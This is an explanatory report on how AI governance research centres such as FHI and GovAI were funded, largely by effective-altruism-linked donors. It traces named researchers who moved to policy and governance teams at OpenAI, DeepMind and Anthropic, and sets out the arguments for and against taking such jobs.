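# From AI governance research institutes to policy teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

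## The institutes, their funders and the lab teams they supply

AI governance is the study of how institutions should develop, regulate and control advanced artificial intelligence. A small group of non-profit and university centres did much of the early research. Since about 2017, some of their staff have taken jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the "frontier labs", as people in the field call the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Most of the centres have received money from donors connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

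Observers interpret these job moves differently. Some say experts are taking their knowledge to the organisations that make the decisions about AI. Others say a single donor network is extending its influence, or that companies are hiring the researchers best placed to criticise them.

### From a philosophy institute to GovAI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 for an initial term of three years, and it lasted nineteen. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders like topics with prestige, a track record and an obvious disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. Its first money came from a private benefactor, James Martin, through the Oxford school that then carried his name. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its life and warns that his history is not unbiased, but it is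 the fullest available account of dates and sums.

For some years FHI's main subject was the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. Its focus gradually shifted to AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more capable than people. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, spoke.

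FHI's researchers at first treated AI safety as the technical problem of building a system that does what its makers intend. They came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to get developers to use it. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program, which grew into the institute's largest team. That year FHI also ran a workshop on malicious uses of AI. The report that followed in 2018 had authors from both the institutes and the labs that later recruited from them, including Miles Brundage and Ben Garfinkel of FHI, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic.

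GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates its start a year earlier, to Dafoe's group at Yale in 2016, and counts itself an Oxford centre from 2018. The two chronologies overlap because Dafoe's work spanned Yale and FHI. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended $299,320 to Yale for research that Dafoe would partly carry out at FHI, and then a further £323,646 to Oxford for the same line of work.

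GovAI left the university in 2021. Sandberg attributes the departure to restrictions that the Philosophy Faculty's administrators imposed. In its 2021 review, GovAI welcomed its new freedom in hiring and fundraising. Garfinkel took over as acting director and Dafoe became president.

GovAI has been independent of Oxford since 2021, but for about three years after that an effective altruism (EA) organisation held legal authority over it. A new charity often begins under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives its donations and is legally responsible for it. GovAI's sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, and later Effective Ventures. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* page says that the institute ran its own affairs but remained under the authority of the sponsor's trustees. It became a fully separate organisation, with its own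 board of directors, only in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024 after a long dispute with its faculty. The faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020, and in late 2023 announced that it would not renew the remaining staff contracts. Getting a single approved grant into FHI's account once took 308 emails, a number that one administrator jokingly made into a unit called the "Oxford". In its closing statement, the institute took some comfort in where work on its subjects had moved, listing "leading AI labs" first.

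### Why effective altruists paid for governance research

Effective altruism also took shape in Oxford, through the philosophers Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, and William MacAskill. In one of the movement's founding papers, Ord compared health programmes in poor countries and found that the best achieved many times more per pound than the worst, so a careless donor could lose 99% of the good the money might have done. Effective altruists concluded that people should compare causes before giving, and look for problems where an extra pound or person would make the greatest difference.

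FHI supplied most of the argument linking extinction risk to AI policy. If extinction would cost humanity its whole future as well as everyone now alive, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal. If advanced AI is among the likelier causes, and few people are working on it, then money goes further there than in a crowded field. And if the danger comes partly from competition, engineering alone will not remove it. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that last point at FHI. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. When the winner takes everything, the teams have reason to do so. Changing that takes rules, agreements or different incentives, which are the subject of governance research.

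A reader can reject the conclusion, for instance, by doubting that AI could cause extinction or by giving less weight to people who do not yet exist. Even someone who accepted it in 2016 would have had to take a lot on trust. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Garfinkel, now its executive director, calls the institute's premise "speculative at the time" and the AI systems of that period "more or less toys". Few conventional funders would have paid for research on that basis, but donors looking for neglected, high-stakes problems did.

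The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its head, Berger, still names Good Ventures as its main funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on its compiler's best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, was next at $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn's money, was at about $35 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund was at $3 million.

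"EA-linked" is a loose label for this group. It fits the Long-Term Future Fund best, since that fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Coefficient Giving funds about a dozen causes, including AI safety, but it shares the effective altruism movement's practice of comparing causes to choose between them, and the movement's website advertised its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. Longview and Tallinn's fund support many of the same organisations. The label describes a funder's place in a network, and doesn't show what a particular donor believes, still less what a researcher whose salary is covered by a grant believes.

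According to FHI's accounts, the institute got 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 from the Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy then granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together about six times what the Martin School had given since the institute began. The hiring freeze left much of the second grant unspent.

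### GovAI's budget

GovAI is the clearest example of what the money bought. In 2021 it raised $3.8 million, which it meant to last several years. In 2025 it spent $11.9 million, nearly double the $6.07 million it spent in 2024. Over those two years its full-time staff, including visitors, grew from about 20 to 40.

About 60% of GovAI's 2025 spending, or roughly $7 million, went on people, including the pay of fellows on short training programmes as well as permanent researchers. Another fifth went on premises, including the one-off cost of fitting out a London office, and the rest went on events, travel and outside services. GovAI's stated purpose is to produce research for people who make decisions about AI and, through training, to relieve the shortage of expertise in the institutions where those people work. It counts AI companies as well as governments among these institutions.

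GovAI's donors have changed less than the sums they give. In 2021 it thanked Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic) and an anonymous donor who gave through Effective Giving. In 2024 it listed Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV and several anonymous donors. For 2025 it named Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and many donors on two giving platforms.

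The annual reports don't list amounts for these funders, so the exact EA-linked share can't be calculated. It is certainly large. Some time before the 2024 separation, GovAI stated on its conflict-of-interest page that most of its funding to date had come from Open Philanthropy alone. The same page rules out donations from companies. At the end of 2024, GovAI planned to hire a professional fundraiser to depend less on a small number of donors, but the institutional funders it named a year later all belonged to the same EA-linked circle.

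### The neighbouring centres

Four other centres do similar work and belong to the same labour market. They differ a good deal in how much they rely on EA-linked money.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, is the institute most closely related to FHI. Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* entry. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director, and he now sits on GovAI's board. CSER studies biological and environmental dangers as well as AI, and its funding is similarly varied. By June 2022 it had received a little over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CSER described one of its early private donors as a member of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. But the Templeton World Charity Foundation,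 which is not an EA funder, supported a large research project there on extreme technological risk. These facts suggest a broader funding base than GovAI's, though they are not enough to calculate each source's share.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University in Washington, studies what new technologies mean for national security. Much of its work concerns China and computer chips. It opened in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, which filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. CSET announced that a later agreement added $42 million and took its total funding for 2019 to 2025 past $100 million. The two sums total $97 million, so on those figures nearly all of CSET's early money came from Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder.

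CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving among its donors. The largest donors that year were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, the charitable arm of DeepMind's owner. The list covers only gifts made during the year, so CSET may still have been spending the earlier grant.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a smaller think tank that works on AI standards, international agreements and "compute governance", which means regulating AI through the specialised chips it needs. Open Philanthropy recommended grants to it of $2,916,898 and, in April 2024, $828,049, about $3.7 million in all. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, and its fiscal sponsor is Rethink Priorities, another think tank. The EA-linked share of its funding is therefore probably high, but this is an inference because no figure for its total budget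 is available.

The Institute for Law and AI, formerly the Legal Priorities Project, works on the legal questions that advanced AI raises. It has close ties to GovAI, which listed the project's 2021 research agenda among its affiliates' work. Some of GovAI's 2025 fellows later took jobs at the institute. It is unclear how much of the institute's income comes from EA-linked funders.

### Three kinds of lab team

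Researchers who leave these centres for a frontier lab can end up doing quite different jobs. For example, people in three different jobs at the same lab would deal with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

Members of the public policy team represent the company to governments and legislators. Given a draft of the code, they would work out what each clause required of the company and agree a position with the lawyers and executives. They would then submit comments and meet officials to represent that position, whatever they privately thought of the clause. At other times they prepare an executive for a hearing or explain a new model to a minister's staff.

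Governance staff research and advise on how the company, and others, should manage advanced AI. Their day is most like a day at GovAI, spent reading, drafting and arguing over a memo. They might ask whether outside reviewers should check that a lab is following its own safety rules, or whether a lab may relax its precautions once a competitor has released a riskier model. GovAI published papers on both questions in 2025. At a lab, however, the memo goes to the leadership, and the public may never see it.

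The frontier-risk team assesses whether a model could cause large-scale harm and sets the rules for what happens if it could. Those rules are usually part of a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. On an ordinary day, someone on the team compares a new model's test results (such as how much it helps a novice with a dangerous biological procedure) with the framework's thresholds and recommends which safeguards the model needs before release.

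The hard part is turning a test score into an estimate of risk, and the institutes do related work on this too. Luca Righetti, at GovAI, estimated what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, causing an expected 12,000 additional deaths a year. Righetti's reviewers gave similar central estimates, with wide uncertainty.

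Labs divide work between these teams differently, and one person may do two of the jobs at once, so a person's work is a better guide to their influence than their job title. A former institute researcher influences what the company asks of governments if they work on the public policy team, and what it does with its own models if they work on the frontier-risk team.

### What counts as a feeder

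People often call GovAI or FHI a "feeder" for the labs, but how common such moves are depends heavily on the definition. Under one exact definition, a governance research institute is a feeder for a frontier lab if someone worked there on AI governance, full-time and for pay, for at least three months, and later took a job on the lab's public policy, governance or frontier-risk team. The route is direct if the lab job was the person's next full-time job, and indirect if another job came between.

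A three-month fellowship counts under this definition. GovAI pays its fellows, who carry out a supervised research project and spend much of their time meeting people in the field. In GovAI's 2024 survey of former fellows, the average respondent thought the programme had brought their career forward by a year. That estimate is generous, because the respondents had reason to be grateful. The programme also has far more applicants than places, so it will pick many people who were heading for such jobs anyway. For both reasons, a former fellow is weaker evidence of an institute's influence than someone who spent years on its staff, and any count should list the two groups separately.

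Moves to a lab through government also count, as indirect routes. Someone might go from GovAI to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and then to Anthropic. The government job may explain the hiring better than the GovAI fellowship does, but leaving such people out would distort the picture, most of all for CSET, whose early leavers went to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. A move to a lab after a secondment is still direct, because a researcher whom GovAI lends to a British ministry for some months remains on GovAI's staff.

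The definition leaves out people with weaker connections: board members, outside co-authors and people who took GovAI's part-time online course. It also leaves out anyone who joined a lab to do technical research. It doesn't cover jobs at Microsoft or at the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the leading labs set up, although GovAI counts both among its alumni's destinations.

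## People who moved to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

There is enough public information about eight people to show how these moves work. Six did research at FHI or GovAI before joining a lab. The other two, Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, ran GovAI's operations and training programmes.

| Lab | Person | At the institute | At the lab | Time at the lab | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
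| Google DeepMind | Allan Dafoe | Founder and director, GovAI, 2016 to 2021 | Head of Long-term Strategy and Governance; later Director of Frontier Safety and Governance | About 2021 to now | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance, Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart | Visiting senior researcher, GovAI, from 2020 | Senior research scientist | Some time after 2020 to now | Same post |
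| Google DeepMind | Toby Shevlane | Researcher and co-author with Dafoe, about 2020 | Research scientist | There by 2023; has since left | Chief executive, Mantic |
| OpenAI | Miles Brundage | Research fellow, FHI, 2016 to 2018 | Research scientist; Head of Policy Research; Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | 2018 to 2024 | Executive director, AVERI |
| OpenAI | Jade Leung | Co-founder and Head of Research and Partnerships, GovAI, 2017 to 2020 | Governance and policy adviser; governance lead | 2021 to 2023 | Vice-chair, UK AI Security Institute |
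| OpenAI | Cullen O'Keefe | Summer intern, GovAI, 2018 | Research scientist on the policy team; other policy and legal roles | 2019 to 2024 | Managing Director of Research, Institute for Law and AI |
| Anthropic | Anne le Roux | Head of Programme Operations, then Head of Partnerships, GovAI, 2021 to 2023 | Chief of staff to the president | From early 2023 | Same post, as of 2024 |
| Anthropic | Emma Bluemke | Research manager, GovAI, about 2022 to 2024 | Building new programmes | From 2024 | Same post, as of 2024 |

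### DeepMind

Allan Dafoe studied war before he worked on AI. As a professor at Yale, he worked on peace between great powers, and on reputation and honour as motives for fighting, according to his Oxford Martin School staff profile, *Allan Dafoe*. As GovAI's director, he introduced its annual report for 2020, and he stepped down in 2021. At about that time he joined DeepMind to lead its Long-term Strategy and Governance Team. His CSER profile, also titled *Allan Dafoe*, lists that post alongside his presidency of GovAI, so he held both for a while.

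The team's work was much like GovAI's. DeepMind advertised several research scientist positions on the team on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The researchers would map the long-term risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and recommend norms and institutions that could improve decisions about it. Many forum readers already knew Dafoe's views on the subject. His essay there on why people should work on AI governance got more votes than any other post in September 2020.

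Dafoe has been at DeepMind for about five years. His title changed to Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, and GovAI's *Team* page now lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance. Jade Leung, GovAI's other co-founder in the table, left her lab after about two years.

Joslyn Barnhart, also a political scientist, was at the University of California, San Diego, when GovAI took her on as a visiting senior researcher in 2020. That year she, Dafoe and two colleagues published a paper arguing that peace between democracies depended on women getting the vote, because women are on average less willing to support the use of force. They based this on survey experiments and data on past conflicts. Barnhart is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

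Toby Shevlane's early work was closer to the decisions that labs face. In 2020 he and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They argued that publishing a flaw in computer security often favours defenders, because somebody can then fix it, but that AI researchers could not assume the same about their own work. By 2023 Shevlane was at DeepMind, where he was lead author of a paper on testing models for capabilities that could cause extreme harm. He has since left to co-found Mantic, which uses AI to make forecasts, and is its chief executive.

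Barnhart and Shevlane had both written with Dafoe before they worked at DeepMind. Senior academics who move often bring former collaborators with them, and Dafoe may have done the same, though either could have got the job without his help. If he did recruit them, much of DeepMind's intake from GovAI resulted from its decision to hire him.

### OpenAI

Miles Brundage was the first of the group to join a lab. By his own account, he was a research fellow at FHI from 2016 to 2018. He still worked there in April 2018, when he discussed AI policy on a Y Combinator podcast, *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), shortly after the report on malicious uses of AI came out. Later that year he became a research scientist on OpenAI's policy team. Arizona State University awarded him his doctorate in 2019.

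Brundage later became OpenAI's Head of Policy Research and then its Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He left in 2024 to work on AI policy independently. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that six years was a long time to stay there by the company's standards.

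Jade Leung helped found GovAI and led it as Head of Research and Partnerships, working from FHI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung* page. BusinessCloud, a British technology news site, dates that job to 2017 to 2020. She then worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 as governance and policy adviser and as governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Of the three people who joined OpenAI, she had held the most senior institute post and stayed there for the shortest time.

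Cullen O'Keefe had the slightest connection to an institute, a summer internship at GovAI in 2018 while he was a student at Harvard Law School. He graduated in May 2019 and joined OpenAI's policy team that August, as he recounted in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum in January 2020. He had led two effective altruism groups at Harvard and called himself an enthusiastic member of the movement.

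O'Keefe only just counts as someone who came through a feeder, because a summer between two years of law school lasts about three months, and he counts only if his GovAI position was paid and full-time. He was a GovAI research affiliate throughout his time at OpenAI and still is.

In that session, someone asked O'Keefe what he did at work. He said the policy team argued inside OpenAI for steps that would help it meet its policy goals, published research on AI policy, and advocated to governments and other companies. He had spent most of his own time on the first two. He read academic papers and primary sources, wrote drafts, collected comments and met colleagues elsewhere in the company. He particularly enjoyed those meetings, because talking to OpenAI's engineers and scientists made the results more technically informed.

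His answer shows that in early 2020 one team at OpenAI did both governance research and public policy. A researcher from GovAI could therefore continue doing governance research there while working alongside the people who lobbied for the company.

O'Keefe stayed for about four and a half years in various policy and legal roles, according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe* page. He left in April 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe* entry, which relies on his LinkedIn profile.

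### Anthropic

Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its first documented hires from GovAI were not researchers. Anne le Roux was part of the small team that set up GovAI as an independent organisation that year. She ran programme operations and later partnerships, and helped evaluate ideas for what GovAI should work on. In early 2023 she became chief of staff to Anthropic's president, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024).

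Emma Bluemke moved from GovAI to Anthropic in 2024. She had managed GovAI's research and fellowships for about two years. Under her, the fellowships grew from a loosely organised group of four people into a large programme with supervision, question-and-answer sessions and career advice. She also co-wrote GovAI papers, including a 2023 survey that asked experts which safety practices AI labs should adopt. GovAI said she would build new programmes at Anthropic but did not specify them.

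Neither move fits the strict definition of a feeder, because a chief of staff to the president doesn't sit on a policy, governance or frontier-risk team, and Bluemke's programmes could have been on any subject. But both women knew GovAI's researchers, funders and plans very well, so they belong in a study of social networks, though not in a measure of the flow of policy expertise.

Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was working on international policy at Anthropic by November 2025, has a looser tie to GovAI. He spoke at an event in its London office that month, and had earlier co-written two GovAI papers on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. One paper covered ways to see where people are using agents, and the other covered the shared technical systems that agents will need. He was an outside co-author, so he doesn't count as someone who moved from GovAI to Anthropic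 either.

### Joint papers

Dafoe had worked with DeepMind's researchers before he joined them. In 2020, while he still ran GovAI, he was first author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Six of the paper's eight authors worked at DeepMind. The paper called on AI researchers to study how agents can find ways of making each other better off, with examples ranging from driving on a busy road to arms control. Dafoe's team also helped organise a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where he spoke alongside Thore Graepel, one of his DeepMind co-authors.

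Writing a paper together lets both sides try out a working relationship without much commitment. DeepMind's scientists could see whether a political scientist had something to offer them, and Dafoe could see whether they took his questions seriously. This plausibly helped lead to the move, though they may already have been discussing a job when they wrote the paper, or he may have moved for separate reasons.

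Co-writing a paper with a lab researcher doesn't predict a move to a lab very well. In 2020, Ben Garfinkel wrote a paper with Andrew Trask of DeepMind on ways to use sensitive data without exposing it. Markus Anderljung worked with Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, on how researchers should describe the social impact of their work. Garfinkel and Anderljung are both still at GovAI.

People also keep writing with the institute after they leave. In 2020, about two years after joining OpenAI, Brundage was lead author of a report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims about safety. OpenAI staff led the project, and the report's 59 authors included three GovAI researchers and six GovAI affiliates. O'Keefe, Leung and Dafoe worked on another GovAI paper that year about the "windfall clause", a promise an AI developer would make to share much of its profits if it ever captured an extremely large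 part of the world economy. O'Keefe was already at OpenAI when the paper came out. Within about a year, Leung had joined him there and Dafoe had gone to DeepMind.

### Fellowships

O'Keefe's internship was an early, informal version of what became GovAI's main training programme. The programme had 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023, 36 in 2024 and roughly 80 in 2025. A fellowship gives someone who wants a lab job finished research, a supervisor who can vouch for them, and introductions. Before he joined OpenAI, O'Keefe had at least a continuing tie to GovAI's researchers.

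Later fellows have joined the labs, although GovAI's reports name only their employers. GovAI's report on 2023 mentioned fellows who had taken full-time jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI. GovAI listed DeepMind as an employer of its 2024 fellows, and GovAI (2026) listed DeepMind and Anthropic for the 2025 fellows. It's unclear which teams they joined, and some may do technical work, which would put them outside the definition.

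Jide Alaga moved from governance research to a technical job at a frontier lab. He co-wrote a GovAI paper proposing that AI developers should pause work together when they find certain dangerous capabilities in a model. He then worked on policy at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. He is now a research scientist on DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment team, according to GovAI's *Jide Alaga* page.

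Fellowships can also lead to jobs outside the AI companies. Lennart Heim arrived at GovAI as a fellow with little experience. He became a research scholar, a one-year visiting position, and then a permanent researcher. Within two years, GovAI considered him a leading figure in the field because of his work on regulating AI through computer chips. After leaving GovAI, he led a team at RAND, the American policy research organisation.

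### Operations jobs

Le Roux's move shows that labs can value an institute's staff for their organisational experience as well as their research. In 2021 she had to set up a new organisation's structures, choose between ideas for its work and keep its partners happy. A fast-growing company needs people who can do that, and it can more easily trust someone with its president's diary and priorities if they already understand its subject.

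GovAI now trains people for such work. In 2026 it piloted an "Applied Track" in its summer fellowship for people with experience in communications, events, fundraising, operations or programme management. Fellows would spend three months on a practical project while learning about AI governance and meeting people in the field. GovAI introduced the track because employers across the field were asking for such staff. It didn't single out the labs, but if labs hire these fellows, more GovAI alumni will hold non-policy jobs that affect how a lab runs.

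### Paths through government

Many people take the first step on this path. Fellows from 2024 went to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the EU's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. GovAI also lends researchers to the British department and to the OECD. In a ministry, they learn how officials read a company's submissions, which rules a regulator could enforce and whom to call, all of which a lab's public policy team would value.

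The second step, from government to a lab, is much harder to see because GovAI's reports mostly cover what people did soon after leaving. Someone who moved from a ministry to a lab two years later would still appear in them as a government placement. In 2025 GovAI built its first full database of alumni careers, which could show how often people take the second step.

Of the eight people in the table, Brundage and Leung have worked in government as well as at an institute and a lab. Brundage worked at a US energy research agency before he went to graduate school. Leung went from GovAI to OpenAI and then to an AI job in the British government, so government experience can't explain why OpenAI hired her. Her time at OpenAI may well help to explain why the government hired her, because in 2023 very few officials had first-hand experience of a frontier lab.

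### Where they went next

Four of the six researchers have left their labs, and none of them went to a rival frontier lab.

Leung played a leading part in setting up the AI Security Institute and became its chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the institute and Downing Street, as the government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

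Jade Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By then she had probably spent longer in government than at OpenAI. She remains the institute's vice-chair and advises the government's AI Taskforce on security. She also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

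In 2025, Brundage co-founded a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he announced in January 2026. He wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it would work out how to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. An auditor would check whether a company's safety and security claims were true, and compare its systems and practices with an agreed standard. Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that he and more than 30 co-authors published a paper on such audits on the day of the announcement.

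The idea resembles that of the 2020 report on checking developers' claims, which Brundage led while working for a developer. He also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage* page, so he now has some part in overseeing his former industry.

O'Keefe went to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), where he is Managing Director of Research and leads the Legal Frontiers team, according to LawAI's *Cullen O’Keefe* page. His 2026 publications cover how governments should use AI within the law and whether anyone can hold an AI system accountable if nobody can monitor it. Of the four, only Shevlane went into business.

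The career path from research institutes does not always end at the labs. Leung, Brundage and O'Keefe each spent between two and six years at OpenAI, then took what they had learned to organisations that test, audit or study companies like it. Someone worried about industry influence could reply that they also took the company's habits of thought with them, and their job titles are not enough to tell whether they did.

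### Hires since 2025

Most of the newest recruits are junior and anonymous. GovAI's July 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scholar* (2026), lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the employers of GovAI alumni. In 2025, however, GovAI gave the AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as examples of where its departing research scholars had gone, and did not mention the three labs. The scholars are generally more experienced than the fellows, so the most experienced people leaving GovAI's programmes were not obviously going to the labs that year.

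OpenAI filled at least one senior policy job from outside the AI governance institutes. In January 2026 it hired Ann O'Leary as vice president of global policy. She came from the law firm Jenner & Block, and had been chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and a leading policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). OpenAI's hires from FHI and GovAI could work out what AI policy should be, but it chose someone who had worked in politics to run its relations with governments. Although this is a single appointment, it fits the difference between a governance team and a public policy team.

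### How the three labs compare

OpenAI was the first of the three companies to hire from the institutes, and it mostly hired people near the start of their careers. Brundage was still a doctoral student, and O'Keefe was three months out of law school. Leung, who joined later, was the exception. In 2018 and 2019 hardly anyone had a long record in AI governance, so companies had to hire people early in their careers or retrain them from other fields. All three had left OpenAI by the end of 2024.

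DeepMind started hiring governance researchers a few years later, and it hired established academics. Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and Barnhart was on the staff of a large American university. Both are still at DeepMind, and only Shevlane has left. Dafoe has risen further within his lab than anyone else in the table who still works at one.

Three people at each lab are too few to show that DeepMind keeps its governance researchers and OpenAI loses them, since one or two personal decisions could produce the whole difference. The public record is also more likely to include well-known people, and changing jobs is one way to get into the news. A former GovAI fellow could have spent three years on a policy team at OpenAI without anybody outside the field noticing.

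Anthropic's hiring pattern is the hardest to interpret, because its two clearest recruits from GovAI were not hired as policy researchers. It may have had less need to look for policy researchers, since two of its founders, Clark and Amodei, had worked on the malicious-use report and so knew FHI's researchers and their ideas from the start.

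## The cases for and against governance researchers joining labs

Allan Dafoe left GovAI for DeepMind because he thought he could do more good inside a lab, while Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought he could do more outside. Their reasons include many of the main arguments on each side.

### The case for going inside

Dafoe explained his move in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation. He was already advising DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg informally, and he thought that advice could matter a great deal. His case for becoming an employee has four premises:

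- AI is probably the most important development in history, and DeepMind's leaders are very likely to influence it.
- At such moments, a lot depends on the character and ideas of a few people, and on who is in the room with them.
- Someone inside the company understands its decisions better than an outside adviser does, and can reach more of the people who make them.
- Hassabis and Legg deserve the help, because they take safety seriously and have the competence and wisdom to act on it.

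Joe Carlsmith points out in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that a new employee will, to a first approximation, strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. So a good adviser to a reckless company could do harm. Carlsmith is a philosopher who came from Open Philanthropy, a funder, rather than a research institute, and he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. But he examined the objections to lab jobs in unusual detail before he started.

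GovAI also bases its training programmes on the premise that expertise is scarce. It says decision-makers often lack basic information about what AI systems can do and which policies they could choose. Two years earlier, GovAI had described the programmes' aim more strongly, saying they were meant to "develop and place" talent. The new wording may not reflect a change in aim, since GovAI still reports where its alumni go. However, its director thinks the shortages are worst in government bodies, so by GovAI's own reasoning a government job looks at least as valuable as a lab job.

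Labs also need people who can get things done. Rohin Shah, who works on technical safety at DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that working out the ideal approach is no longer his team's bottleneck. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, the bottleneck is getting obviously useful measures through a complicated organisation. If the same is true of governance, an employee who can get the company to adopt a safeguard may be more useful than another outside paper recommending it.

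People outside the EA network find the argument persuasive too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a frequent critic of both the industry and the government, joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead a team working on AI policy and the company's internal governance. He told Axios (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026) that a frontier lab was a new kind of institution and that he had a chance to shape it while it was still forming.

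### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours has grown more cautious about lab jobs. *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, an earlier version of its advice, said that many roles had a high potential for reducing risk and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards as an advantage. The current version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), says "some roles" instead of "many roles" and no longer lists shaping the lab as an advantage.

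Arden Koehler and 80,000 Hours (2024) announced the revision, saying that events over the previous year had made them more concerned. The revised article describes several of these events at OpenAI. In autumn 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. The following spring, senior safety staff resigned, reportedly without receiving the computing power the company had publicly promised them.

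The organisation's verdict is now "it's complicated". It still thinks some jobs aimed directly at reducing risk are among the best available, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. These include some governance research and advocacy, and writing the company's safety policies. It advises readers to avoid most other lab jobs, which mainly speed up AI development, unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders.

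It also says that influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job there. Influencing decisions was the main reason Dafoe gave for joining, which seems at odds with this advice. But he already had the chief executive's attention and joined as the head of a team, while most of the organisation's readers would join as junior staff.

80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at labs often do useful work, such as contributing to the US executive order on AI safety, but warns that they are helping to write the rules for their own employer and its competitors. The organization also discloses its own connection to the industry through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

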